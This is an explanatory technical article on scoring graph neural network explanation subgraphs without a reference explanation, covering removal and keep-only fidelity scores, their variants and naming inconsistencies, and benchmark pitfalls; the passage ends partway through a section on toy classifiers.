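# Scoring explanation subgraphs without a reference explanation: how removal and keep-only tests work and where they mislead

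## Explanation subgraphs and the missing reference explanation

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships or replies. Nodes may also have features, which are lists of numbers that record, for example, an atom's element. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that makes predictions from a graph by repeatedly passing messages along its edges. It may predict something about the whole graph (such as whether a molecule causes mutations), about one node, or about a possible link between two nodes.

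People use GNNs in drug design, fraud detection and recommendation, and they often want a reason for a prediction before they act on it. The usual answer is an explanation subgraph, a small set of edges, nodes or features that a method identifies as responsible for the prediction. An explanation is post-hoc if it is produced after training, for a model that wasn't designed to explain its predictions. Explanation subgraphs are difficult to judge because most real graphs have no reference explanation, meaning a known correct answer to compare them with. Many papers call this the "ground truth".

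### How a GNN computes a prediction

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019) divides each layer of a GNN into three steps. First, the model computes a message for each pair of connected nodes from their current representations. Each node then aggregates the messages from its neighbours. Finally, an update function combines the result with the node's own representation.

In a simple example, three nodes in a row, a–b–c, have the single features 1, 2 and 4. Each node receives its neighbours' numbers as messages, aggregates them by summing, and updates its value by adding its own number. After one layer, a has the value 1 + 2 = 3, b has 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, and c has 4 + 2 = 6. The value at a does not yet depend on c. After a second layer, a has the value 3 + 7 = 10, which depends on c because b's 7 includes c's original 4. In general, after L layers a node's value depends on everything within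 L edges of it. To classify the whole graph, the model pools the node values, for instance by adding them (3 + 7 + 6 = 16 after one layer), and converts the result into class probabilities. Real layers work on vectors, with trained weights and a nonlinear function in the update.

The toy layer is close to a Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), whose update is

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(\ell)}\big)\,h_v^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(\ell-1)}\Big)$$

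Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the representation of node v after layer ℓ, N(v) is the set of its neighbours, ε is a fixed or learned number, and MLP is a small ordinary neural network. The layer uses a sum because, as *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) points out, a mean can give the same result for different neighbourhoods. For example, two neighbours with feature 1 and five neighbours with feature 1 both have a mean of 1, but their sums are 2 and 5.

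A Graph Convolutional Network (GCN) scales each contribution by the degrees of the two nodes, where a node's degree is the number of edges it has. In the standard form, each node also counts as its own neighbour, and the model divides each contribution by the square root of the product of the two degrees. The degrees in the example become 2, 3 and 2, and b's new value is 2/3 + 1/√6 + 4/√6, or about 2.71, compared with 7 from the plain sum. A Graph Attention Network (GAT) computes the weights from the node representations and makes each node's incoming weights add up to one. With weights of 0.1 on a, 0.3 on b itself and 0.6 on c, b's new value would be 3.1. So in a GCN or a GAT, unlike in a GIN, the weight on one edge depends on which other edges are present.

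### What an explainer returns

An explainer takes a trained model and an input and returns the parts of the input it identifies as responsible for the prediction. It usually scores every edge or node first, and someone then has to choose a cutoff to get a subgraph. The cutoff is part of the explanation, but the scores don't determine where it should be. If five edges score 0.95, 0.90, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 keeps two of them, and a top-k rule with k = 3 keeps three. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, keep the top 25% for every explainer they compare.

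GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, was the first explainer designed specifically for GNNs. It looks for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the model's prediction Y:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S\big)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained model is fixed, so H(Y) is a constant, and the task reduces to finding a small subgraph on which the model is as certain as possible. Trying every subgraph is out of the question: a graph with only 30 edges has about a billion sets of edges to choose from. GNNExplainer therefore learns a mask M, with one adjustable number per edge. A sigmoid function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result multiplies the corresponding entry of the adjacency matrix A, the table of which nodes share an edge. To explain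 a predicted class ŷ, gradient descent then adjusts M to minimise

$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=\hat{y} \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M),\; X\big)$$

where Φ is the trained model and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Ying and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the mask, since otherwise keeping nearly everything could be a good solution, and an entropy penalty that pushes each value towards 0 or 1. At the end they drop the low values, and what remains is the explanation subgraph.

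During the search, an edge with mask value 0.4 is partly present, but after the cut it is either kept or removed, so the model's output on the final subgraph can differ from the output that the search optimised. The user must also choose the subgraph's size. On their synthetic graphs, Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the known reference explanation, which a user without a reference cannot do. On real graphs, they set it to 10.

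In a self-explaining GNN, one part of the model picks a subgraph and a second part predicts from it. The two parts are trained together, but this alone does not guarantee that the subgraph is the real reason for the prediction.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people take to be the right reason for a prediction, and faithful if it agrees with what the model relies on. Suppose a model calls a molecule mutagenic because the molecule is large, and the molecule also happens to contain a chemical group known to cause mutations. An explanation that marks this group would seem plausible to a chemist but misdescribe the model. Marking atoms all over the molecule would be more faithful, although it would look useless. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) cautions against conflating the two criteria.

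Comparing an explanation subgraph with a reference explanation measures plausibility directly. It measures faithfulness only if the model uses the reference subgraph to make its prediction, and most problems with reference explanations come from assuming that it does.

### Where reference explanations come from

A person can underline the words that make a film review negative, but graphs are harder to annotate, partly because they are so abstract, as the benchmark paper *BAGEL* (2022) observes. REDDIT-BINARY, one of the real datasets that Ying and colleagues use, consists of 2,000 discussion threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges. In question-and-answer threads, two or three users typically connect to many others who have few connections of their own. This pattern is recognisable, but no specific small set of replies is the reason for the label.

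Chemistry provides a stronger basis for a reference explanation. MUTAG, as Ying and colleagues use it, contains 4,337 molecules labeled for their mutagenic effect on a bacterium (some papers call the same collection Mutagenicity). Chemists know that the groups NO₂ (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) and NH₂ are mutagenic, and researchers treat these groups, often with the carbon ring they are attached to, as the reference. One molecule can contain several of these groups, so Agarwal and colleagues accept any of the valid references and score an explanation by its best match. They use the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements that the explanation and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either. Molecules that are not mutagenic raise another difficulty, because nobody can mark the absence of a group as a subgraph.

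Most evaluations with a reference therefore use synthetic graphs, into which researchers plant a small pattern, or motif, that determines the label. Ying and colleagues built Tree-Cycles by attaching 80 six-node cycles to random nodes of a balanced binary tree, and Tree-Grid by attaching 3-by-3 grids to the same kind of tree. The model classifies nodes, and the motif around a node serves as the reference. The standard synthetic dataset for classifying whole graphs is BA-2Motifs, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), the paper that introduced PGExplainer. Each graph has a random base, grown by the Barabási–Albert procedure, with either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle attached, and the model must identify which motif is present. The version in common use has 1,000 graphs, 500 of each class. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*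 (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) still tests on both MUTAG and BA-2Motifs.

### When the planted motif is not the model's reason

Planting a motif determines how the researcher assigns the labels, but the model may predict them in another way. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) makes this the main point of its critique of existing benchmarks, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) explains the pitfalls that the earlier paper identified.

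A model that separates motif A from motif B can learn to answer "A" by default and switch only when it detects B. Motif A then plays no part in the computation, so a faithful explainer will not find it. A model may also need only a fragment of a motif. The house in BA-2Motifs is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so only that edge distinguishes the classes, but the reference contains all six edges of the house. In both cases, a faithful explanation scores lower against the reference. The same happens when the model is weak or its architecture forces the computation through other parts of the graph.

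Bad explanations can also score well. On some benchmarks, a method can find the motif without using the trained model, either by taking a node's nearest neighbours or by running personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes from the links alone. Chaszczewicz cites a 2022 comparison by Amara and colleagues in which simple baselines like these almost always beat the more sophisticated explainers on the original synthetic datasets. A high score on those datasets is therefore poor evidence that an explainer reveals anything about the model.

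Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a shortcut in BA-2Motifs. The average degree is 2 in every graph with a cycle motif and 2.08 in every graph with a house motif. Each graph has 25 nodes, so the cycle graphs have 25 edges and the house graphs have 26. Every node starts with the same feature. If that feature is 1, a single layer that adds each node's feature to those of its neighbors gives the node a value of 1 plus its degree. These values sum to 75 for a cycle graph and 77 for a house graph, so a model could classify every graph correctly by counting edges, without locating a motif.

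To see whether any model does something like this, Fontanesi and colleagues trained three: a GIN, another convolutional network (GC), and a graph echo state network (GESN), which leaves its message-passing weights untrained. All three reached perfect accuracy. The researchers then compared the explanations with the planted motif and with a second reference, the nodes of degree greater than 3, which raise the average degree. They started with GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients, CAM and a baseline of random scores. They dropped GNNExplainer as unreliable after the comparison with the planted motif, where its results were mostly closer to the random baseline than to those of the other two explainers. Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients between an empty input and the real one, and CAM reads each node's contribution off the final layer. The table gives the agreement on BA-2Motifs as AUROC,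 where 1 is a perfect ranking of the nodes and 0.5 is chance.

| Explainer | Reference | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | planted motif | 0.776 | 1.0 | 0.893 |
| Integrated Gradients | high-degree nodes | 1.0 | 0.412 | 0.958 |
| CAM | planted motif | 0.769 | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| CAM | high-degree nodes | 1.0 | 0.812 | 0.965 |

For the GESN, the planted motif looks like the wrong reference. Anyone who had only that reference would have blamed the explainers for a score of about 0.77. The evidence is indirect, since it relies on explainers to infer what the model does, but two quite different explainers are unlikely to both rise to exactly 1.0 by chance. The evidence for the GC model is less clear. Fontanesi and colleagues group it with the GIN as a model that learned the motif, but on this dataset both explainers agree better with the high-degree nodes.

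This also complicates comparisons between architectures. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) cites a finding by Longa and colleagues that GINs are substantially harder for explainers than GCNs. If explanations are scored against a planted motif, a gap like that could mean that the explainers fail on GINs, or that the GINs based their predictions on something other than the motif.

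Faber and colleagues still recommended using references, but in synthetic benchmarks where the references are safer. They also distrusted scores that work by altering the graph. Their own three benchmarks, named in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, are infection, community and saturation, and no explainer they tested did well on all of them. Agarwal and colleagues followed with ShapeGGen, a generator designed to avoid the known pitfalls. Other work uses real molecules. Tortorella (2025) mines 15 molecular datasets for motifs that separate the classes and that a GNN can learn, and uses them as stand-in references. Rymarczyk (2025) presents B-XAIC, a benchmark of real molecules with tasks where the reason behind each label is known. These are better references for the *label*, but the fact that a GNN can learn a motif still does not show that a particular trained GNN relies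 on it.

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an explanation should be judged against the model's behaviour, and it evaluates explainers without a reference explanation. The basic method is to delete either the explanation subgraph or everything else from the input and measure how much the model's output changes. A large change when the subgraph is removed (the score Fid+) and a small change when only the subgraph is kept (Fid−) count in the explanation's favour.

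## The basic scores: remove the subgraph, or keep only the subgraph

Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic, and an explainer marks the molecule's NO₂ group as the reason. Deleting the group lowers the probability to 0.35, while keeping only the group lowers it to 0.60. Fid+ is the drop after removal, 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and Fid− is the drop when only the group remains, 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Researchers read a high Fid+ as a sign that the subgraph was necessary for the prediction, and a low Fid− as a sign that it was sufficient.

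Over N graphs, the scores are averages of these drops:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{+}^{\mathrm{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{c_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{c_i}\Big) \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{-}^{\mathrm{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{c_i} - f(S_i)_{c_i}\Big)$$

Here $G_i$ is a graph, $S_i$ is its explanation subgraph, and $G_i \setminus S_i$ is the complement, or the rest of the graph. The model $f$ gives class $c_i$ the probability $f(\cdot)_{c_i}$, where $c_i$ is usually the class the model predicts on the whole graph.

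The inputs are a trained model, a set of graphs and one subgraph per graph. The model runs three times on each graph: on the whole graph, on the subgraph's complement, and on the subgraph alone. Each score is a single number between −1 and 1. The procedure needs no retraining, but it needs a definite subgraph, so soft scores must first be converted to one with a cutoff. The formulas don't specify exactly what "deleting" part of a graph means.

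The label form ignores probabilities and counts how often the predicted class ŷ changes:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{+}^{\mathrm{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(G_i \setminus S_i) \neq \hat{y}(G_i)\big] \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{-}^{\mathrm{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(S_i) \neq \hat{y}(G_i)\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, removing the NO₂ group lowers the probability to 0.35 and flips the label, while keeping only the group gives 0.60 and preserves it. In label form, Fid+ is therefore 1 and Fid− is 0, the best possible values. The probability form gives a less favorable result, because the group alone recovers only two thirds of the model's original confidence. The label form also jumps at the threshold. If removal had lowered the probability to 0.51, the molecule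 would have scored 0 on Fid+, and at 0.49 it would have scored 1.

### Where the scores came from

The removal test for GNNs goes back to 2019, when Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted several explanation methods from image classifiers. To compare these methods, they gave every node a saliency value between 0 and 1, occluded all nodes with a value above 0.01, and measured the drop in the model's accuracy, which they called "fidelity".

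On TOX21, a set of molecules labeled for toxicity, occluding the nodes that a gradient method had marked lowered the model's accuracy by 0.53, compared with 0.11 to 0.19 for the other four methods. On BACE, another molecular dataset, the drop was between 0.35 and 0.38 for all five methods. These numbers are hard to compare because the fixed cutoff let the methods remove very different shares of a graph. Pope and colleagues did not run the opposite test, which gives the model only the marked nodes.

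Researchers working on text had both tests by the end of that year. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. To check whether a model relied on the passages that an explanation picks out, they proposed two scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

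The text is x, the marked words are r, and m gives the probability of the predicted class j. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the probability forms of Fid+ and Fid−, with words in place of nodes and edges. A negative comprehensiveness means that deleting the marked words made the predicted class more probable, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive. They credit the idea of this deletion to a 2007 paper by Zaidan and colleagues, and the two notions to a 2019 paper by Yu and colleagues.

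For soft scores, they offered two options. One selects the top-scoring words, taking as many as people marked on average in that dataset. The other averages the result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

Their results on film reviews show why faithfulness is worth measuring separately. They compared attention weights, which a model computes internally, with LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs. Attention agreed better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But deleting LIME's words lowered the model's confidence more (0.187 against 0.129, with 0.058 for random words). So attention gave the more plausible explanation, but by this score it was less faithful. The test somewhat favours LIME, since LIME also finds its words by altering the input and observing the output. DeYoung and colleagues called how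 to measure faithfulness an open question.

A survey by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, popularized the names Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. They took the removal score from Pope and colleagues, added a keep-only score, and gave each an accuracy form and a probability form. They prefer the probability form because it is more sensitive. They also compared seven explainers with random importance scores on six datasets, reasoning that a useful metric should separate a good explainer from a random one.

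The two scores could disagree sharply about the same explainer. On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer had the best Fid− of all, 0.02, but its Fid+ was only 0.11, far below the 0.49 that random scores achieved. The model could predict almost perfectly from PGExplainer's subgraphs alone, but removing them had little effect on its predictions.

On the same dataset, GNNExplainer's Fid− was 0.53, about the same as the random baseline's 0.54, even though its search in effect optimises a soft version of the keep-only test. Cutting the soft mask down to a subgraph at the end may be part of the reason.

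*BAGEL* applied the scores from *ERASER* to graphs in 2022 and kept their names. It uses them for explanations that consist only of nodes or edges, and averages them over the same five cutoffs. Fid+ and comprehensiveness are therefore the same quantity, introduced to GNN research separately under two names.

### Comparing with the true label or with the model's prediction

Pope and colleagues measured a drop in *accuracy*, which depends on the true labels, whereas the label form above uses only the model's own predictions. *GraphFramEx* (2022), an evaluation framework by Amara and colleagues, treats this as a choice between explaining the *phenomenon* and explaining the *model*. A chemist might use a GNN to explain a phenomenon, such as what makes molecules mutagenic. Explaining the model means explaining how it computes its predictions, including the wrong ones.

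The software library PyTorch Geometric implements both versions. The documentation for PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* describes a function that takes an explainer and an explanation and returns two numbers, Fid+ and Fid−. For phenomenon explanations, the removal score is

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,G \setminus S} = y_i\big)\Big|$$

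where $y_i$ is the true label, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction on the whole graph, and $\hat{y}_i^{\,G \setminus S}$ is the prediction after removal. For model explanations, it is

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{+} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,G \setminus S} = \hat{y}_i\big)$$

which is the share of flipped labels. Fid− has the same two forms, with the prediction on the subgraph alone. The documentation gives only label forms, so anyone who wants the probability version has to compute it separately.

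Without the absolute value bars, the phenomenon formula is just the drop in accuracy, so correcting a wrong prediction by removing the subgraph lowers the explanation's score. The table shows what one graph contributes to the removal score under each definition.

| Prediction before → after removal | Drop in accuracy | Phenomenon (absolute value) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| right → right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
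| right → wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong → right | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong → same wrong class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong → different wrong class | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The case in the last row requires at least three classes. With only two, the phenomenon and model formulas in PyTorch Geometric give identical results on every graph, but the accuracy drop can still differ a great deal from them. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 molecules correctly, and removing the subgraph flips 40 of the correct predictions and 10 of the wrong ones. Both formulas give 0.50, the share of predictions that flipped. Accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, so the accuracy drop is 0.30.

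It is not always clear which version a paper used. Yuan and colleagues write their accuracy form as a difference without absolute values and call it a change in accuracy, but they define $y_i$ as the "original prediction" of the graph. Under that definition, the first term is always 1 and the score is the share of predictions that flip, which is 0.50 in the example. If $y_i$ is instead the true label, the score is 0.30. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) defines $y_i$ as the true label.

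The natural standard for judging faithfulness is the model's own prediction. If a model wrongly classifies a molecule as mutagenic, an explanation that identifies the reason for that prediction is still faithful. Scoring against the true label would make the score depend on the quality of the model as well as the quality of the explanation.

### Counting flips, and comparing whole distributions

Tan and colleagues arrived at the label forms from another direction. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) borrows two terms from the theory of causal inference. The probability of necessity (PN) is the percentage of graphs whose predicted label changes when the explanation subgraph is gone. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the percentage whose label stays the same when only the subgraph remains. In the notation used here, with percentages written as fractions,

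$$\mathrm{PN} = \mathrm{Fid}_{+}^{\mathrm{label}} \qquad \mathrm{PS} = 1 - \mathrm{Fid}_{-}^{\mathrm{label}}$$

so high values are good for both. Despite the word "probability", neither depends on how confident the model is. In the invented example, the NO₂ group counts as both necessary and sufficient.

Tan and colleagues tested four explainers, including their own, CF², which searches for a small subgraph that passes both tests. One of their datasets was a selection of 2,301 MUTAG molecules in which the label matches whether the molecule has an NO₂ group on a benzene ring.

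| Explainer | PN | PS | Average size (edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 71.79% | 97.44% | 15.00 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.26% | 7.48% | 7.72 |
| Gem | 83.01% | 76.42% | 15.00 |
| CF² | 97.44% | 100.00% | 14.95 |

GNNExplainer does well on PS, as expected from its search objective. CF-GNNExplainer, which searches for the smallest deletion that changes the prediction, does well on PN, but its subgraphs almost never preserve the prediction on their own. CF² optimises for both and scores highest on both, partly because its objective uses the same two conditions that PN and PS count. Still, the results show that a single subgraph of about 15 edges can usually pass both tests on these molecules.

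The percentage of flips can also fail to distinguish explainers. On Tree-Cycles, all four scored 100% on the removal test (PN), while their scores on the keep-only test (PS) ranged from 29.89% to 81.94%.

The *unfaithfulness* score of Agarwal and colleagues keeps more information than either form of Fid−. It compares the model's probabilities for all classes, before and after everything outside the explanation is gone. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, print it as

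$$U = 1 - \exp\big(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{orig}} \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{expl}})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The exponential maps it to the range from 0 to 1, and a lower U is better. For the NO₂ group, the original distribution is (0.90, 0.10) and the keep-only distribution is (0.60, 0.40), so the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.1 ln(0.10/0.40) ≈ 0.226 and U is about 0.20.

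With three or more classes, U can reflect changes that Fid− does not. If the probabilities go from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the predicted class's probability is unchanged, so Fid− is 0, but U is again about 0.20.

The two scores also treat extra confidence differently. Suppose the NO₂ group alone had raised the probability from 0.90 to 0.99. Fid− would be −0.09, which counts as better than a perfect match, while U would be about 0.13, a penalty. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the average Fid− of SubgraphX, an explainer that searches for connected subgraphs, was negative on five of the six datasets and reached −0.11 on a dataset of Twitter posts. A subgraph that makes the model more confident is useful if the aim is to find evidence for a class, but if the aim is to reproduce the model's output on the whole graph, the extra confidence is an error that Fid− rewards.

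### Combining the two scores

Since an explanation should do well on both tests, many papers combine them into one number. The simplest way is to subtract. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), by Zheng and colleagues, calls the difference Fid_Δ:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\Delta} = \mathrm{Fid}_{+} - \mathrm{Fid}_{-}$$

For the NO₂ group, Fid_Δ is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. In the probability form, the output on the whole graph appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves $f(S) - f(G \setminus S)$, or 0.60 − 0.35 for the molecule. Fid_Δ therefore depends only on the model's outputs for the subgraph and its complement, and would be the same if the model had given the whole molecule 0.70 instead of 0.90.

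*GraphFramEx* combines the scores into a *characterization score*, a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

$$C = \frac{w_{+} + w_{-}}{\dfrac{w_{+}}{\mathrm{Fid}_{+}} + \dfrac{w_{-}}{1 - \mathrm{Fid}_{-}}}$$

With equal weights this simplifies to the version in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022):

$$C = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}_{+}\,(1 - \mathrm{Fid}_{-})}{\mathrm{Fid}_{+} + (1 - \mathrm{Fid}_{-})}$$

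For the NO₂ group, C = 2 × 0.55 × 0.70 / (0.55 + 0.70) = 0.616. The weights let a user give one test more influence. A weight of 0.8 on Fid+ and 0.2 on the keep-only term gives 0.575, and swapping the weights gives 0.664. In the label form, C with equal weights equals $F_{NS}$, the harmonic mean of PN and PS that Tan and colleagues use to rank explainers.

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an excellent result on one test can't make up for a very poor result on the other, as it can with subtraction. The two formulas can therefore rank the same explainers in opposite orders. This happens with the averages that Yuan and colleagues report for BA-2Motifs, where every explanation leaves out 70% of the graph. The last two columns below are calculated from their Fid+ and Fid− using the formulas above.

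| Explainer | Fid+ | Fid− | Fid_Δ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| PGExplainer | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.47 |

PGExplainer ranks second by Fid_Δ but last by C, well below random scores. Both formulas are valid, but they give different weight to a nearly perfect keep-only result when removal has little effect, and a single combined number hides this difference. Random scores get a C of 0.47 here (bottom row), so a C that looks like half marks may be no better than random.

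The characterization score, C, can also break down in the probability form, because a harmonic mean only makes sense for positive numbers and Fid+ is negative whenever removing the subgraph makes the model more confident. With Fid+ = −0.05 and Fid− = 0.30, C is about −0.11, which has no clear meaning. The label form, which counts flips, avoids this because both of its inputs lie between 0 and 1.

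### Names and signs that vary between papers

"Fid+" usually means the removal score, but not in every paper. Zhang and colleagues introduce Fidelity+ in the usual way, as the change in prediction when the important parts are removed. They then define Fid+ as how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction, with a formula that runs the model on that subgraph, and give Fid− the removal formula.

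The same appendix gives the characterization score, C, in its standard form, but using these printed definitions in it reverses the ranking. Removing the NO₂ group flips the label and keeping only that group preserves it, so the group should get a C of 1. With the definitions swapped, Fid+ and 1 − Fid− are both 0, and C falls to its minimum (strictly, the formula divides by zero). The slip does not affect the new metric that Zhang and colleagues propose, which uses neither score.

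*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* also swaps the roles of Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, although it cites Yuan and colleagues for both definitions. Its Fidelity+ starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring features one by one, and a fast rise in the prediction is good. Its Fidelity− removes edges in order of importance, and a fast drop is good. Both are curves over many steps rather than differences between two runs. A reader who applied the usual rule that Fidelity− should be low would look for a small drop and pick the worst explanation.

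Formulas also differ in how they treat the sign of the change. *GInX-Eval* (2023) takes the absolute value of each graph's change before averaging, in both the probability and the accuracy forms, and it compares with the true label. Under a formula like that, SubgraphX's score on the Twitter posts would go from −0.11, which is better than perfect, to at least +0.11, which is mediocre, because an average of absolute values cannot be smaller than the absolute value of the average.

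The word "fidelity" on its own is also used inconsistently. Pope and colleagues use it for the effect of removal. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses it for how close the prediction on the subgraph is to the prediction on the whole graph. RDT-Fidelity, a score in *BAGEL*, keeps the features that the explanation marks, replaces the others with random values drawn from the dataset, and measures how often the predicted label stays the same. "Sufficiency" can be confusing too, because the *ERASER* score by that name measures a drop and should be low, while the probability of sufficiency should be high.

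| Name in the paper | Source | Input to the model | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Pope and colleagues | graph without the marked nodes | high |
| Fidelity+ | Yuan and colleagues | graph without the subgraph | high |
| Comprehensiveness | DeYoung and colleagues; *BAGEL* | input without the marked part | high |
| Probability of necessity | Tan and colleagues | graph without the subgraph | high |
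| Fidelity− | Yuan and colleagues | subgraph only | low |
| Sufficiency | DeYoung and colleagues; *BAGEL* | marked part only | low |
| Probability of sufficiency | Tan and colleagues | subgraph only | high |
| Unfaithfulness | Agarwal and colleagues | marked part only | low |
| RDT-Fidelity | *BAGEL* | marked features, the rest randomised | high |
| Fid+ (swapped) | Zhang and colleagues | subgraph only | low |
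| Fid− (swapped) | Zhang and colleagues | graph without the subgraph | high |

When the code is available, you can tell which score is which by testing two extreme explanations. If the explanation is the entire graph, the keep-only run repeats the original run, so the keep-only drop must be exactly 0. The removal drop must be exactly 0 for an empty explanation, because nothing is removed. The probability form is better for this check because a score in the label form can also be 0 when the probabilities change but the predicted class does not.

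## What the scores capture of necessity and sufficiency

Fid− and Fid+ are each computed from a single change to the graph, but calling a subgraph "sufficient" or "necessary" is a claim about many possible changes.

### Strict sufficiency and strict necessity

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines strict versions of sufficiency and necessity. An explanation subgraph is *strictly sufficient* if no change to the rest of the graph changes the model's output. It is *strictly necessary* if every change to the subgraph changes the output, and *strictly faithful* if it meets both conditions.

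Suppose a molecule has 30 bonds and an explanation marks 6 of them, leaving 24 in the complement. Counting only deletions of bonds, there are 2²⁴ − 1 (about 16.8 million) ways to change the complement and 2⁶ − 1 = 63 ways to change the explanation. Fid− uses only one of the changes to the complement, deleting all 24 unmarked bonds, and Fid+ uses only one of the changes to the explanation, deleting all 6 marked bonds. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) sorts the common scores by the kind of change they make, and only its own Extension Sufficiency Test allows every kind of change to the complement.

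Changes that the scores don't test can strongly affect the prediction. In RedBlueNodes, a synthetic dataset from *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), the task is to predict whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. If a model has learned this rule exactly and the graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, an explanation that names one red node gets a perfect Fid− of 0, because one red node and no blue ones still satisfy the rule. But deleting only the other two red nodes leaves one red and two blue, which flips the prediction. The complement therefore has a strong influence, but Fid− doesn't reflect this because the effects of its two red and two blue nodes cancel out when all four are removed together.

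Fid+ also doesn't penalize an explanation for including bonds that the model ignores. If an explanation contains the bonds that the model relies on plus a few that it ignores, deleting the whole explanation changes the prediction as much as deleting only the bonds that matter, so Fid+ is the same. The larger explanation isn't strictly necessary, though, because deleting only the ignored bonds would change nothing.

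### "A or B", "A and B", and "no M"

Three toy classifiers show what the scores can and can't distinguish. Suppose a graph contains two motifs, A and B, and an unrelated part D, but no motif M. Each classifier outputs 1 when its rule holds and 0 otherwise, so the probability and label forms of the scores agree.

| Rule | Subgraph named | Output on subgraph alone | Output after removal | Fid− | Fid+ |
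|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A or B; A and B | D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| no M | any subgraph | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A molecule with two NO₂ groups is an example of "A or B" when either group is enough for the model to predict "mutagenic". If the explainer selects only one group, removing it leaves the other, so the prediction doesn't change and Fid+ is 0. The unrelated part D also scores 0, so a reader who looked only at Fid+ would conclude that the model doesn't use the selected group.

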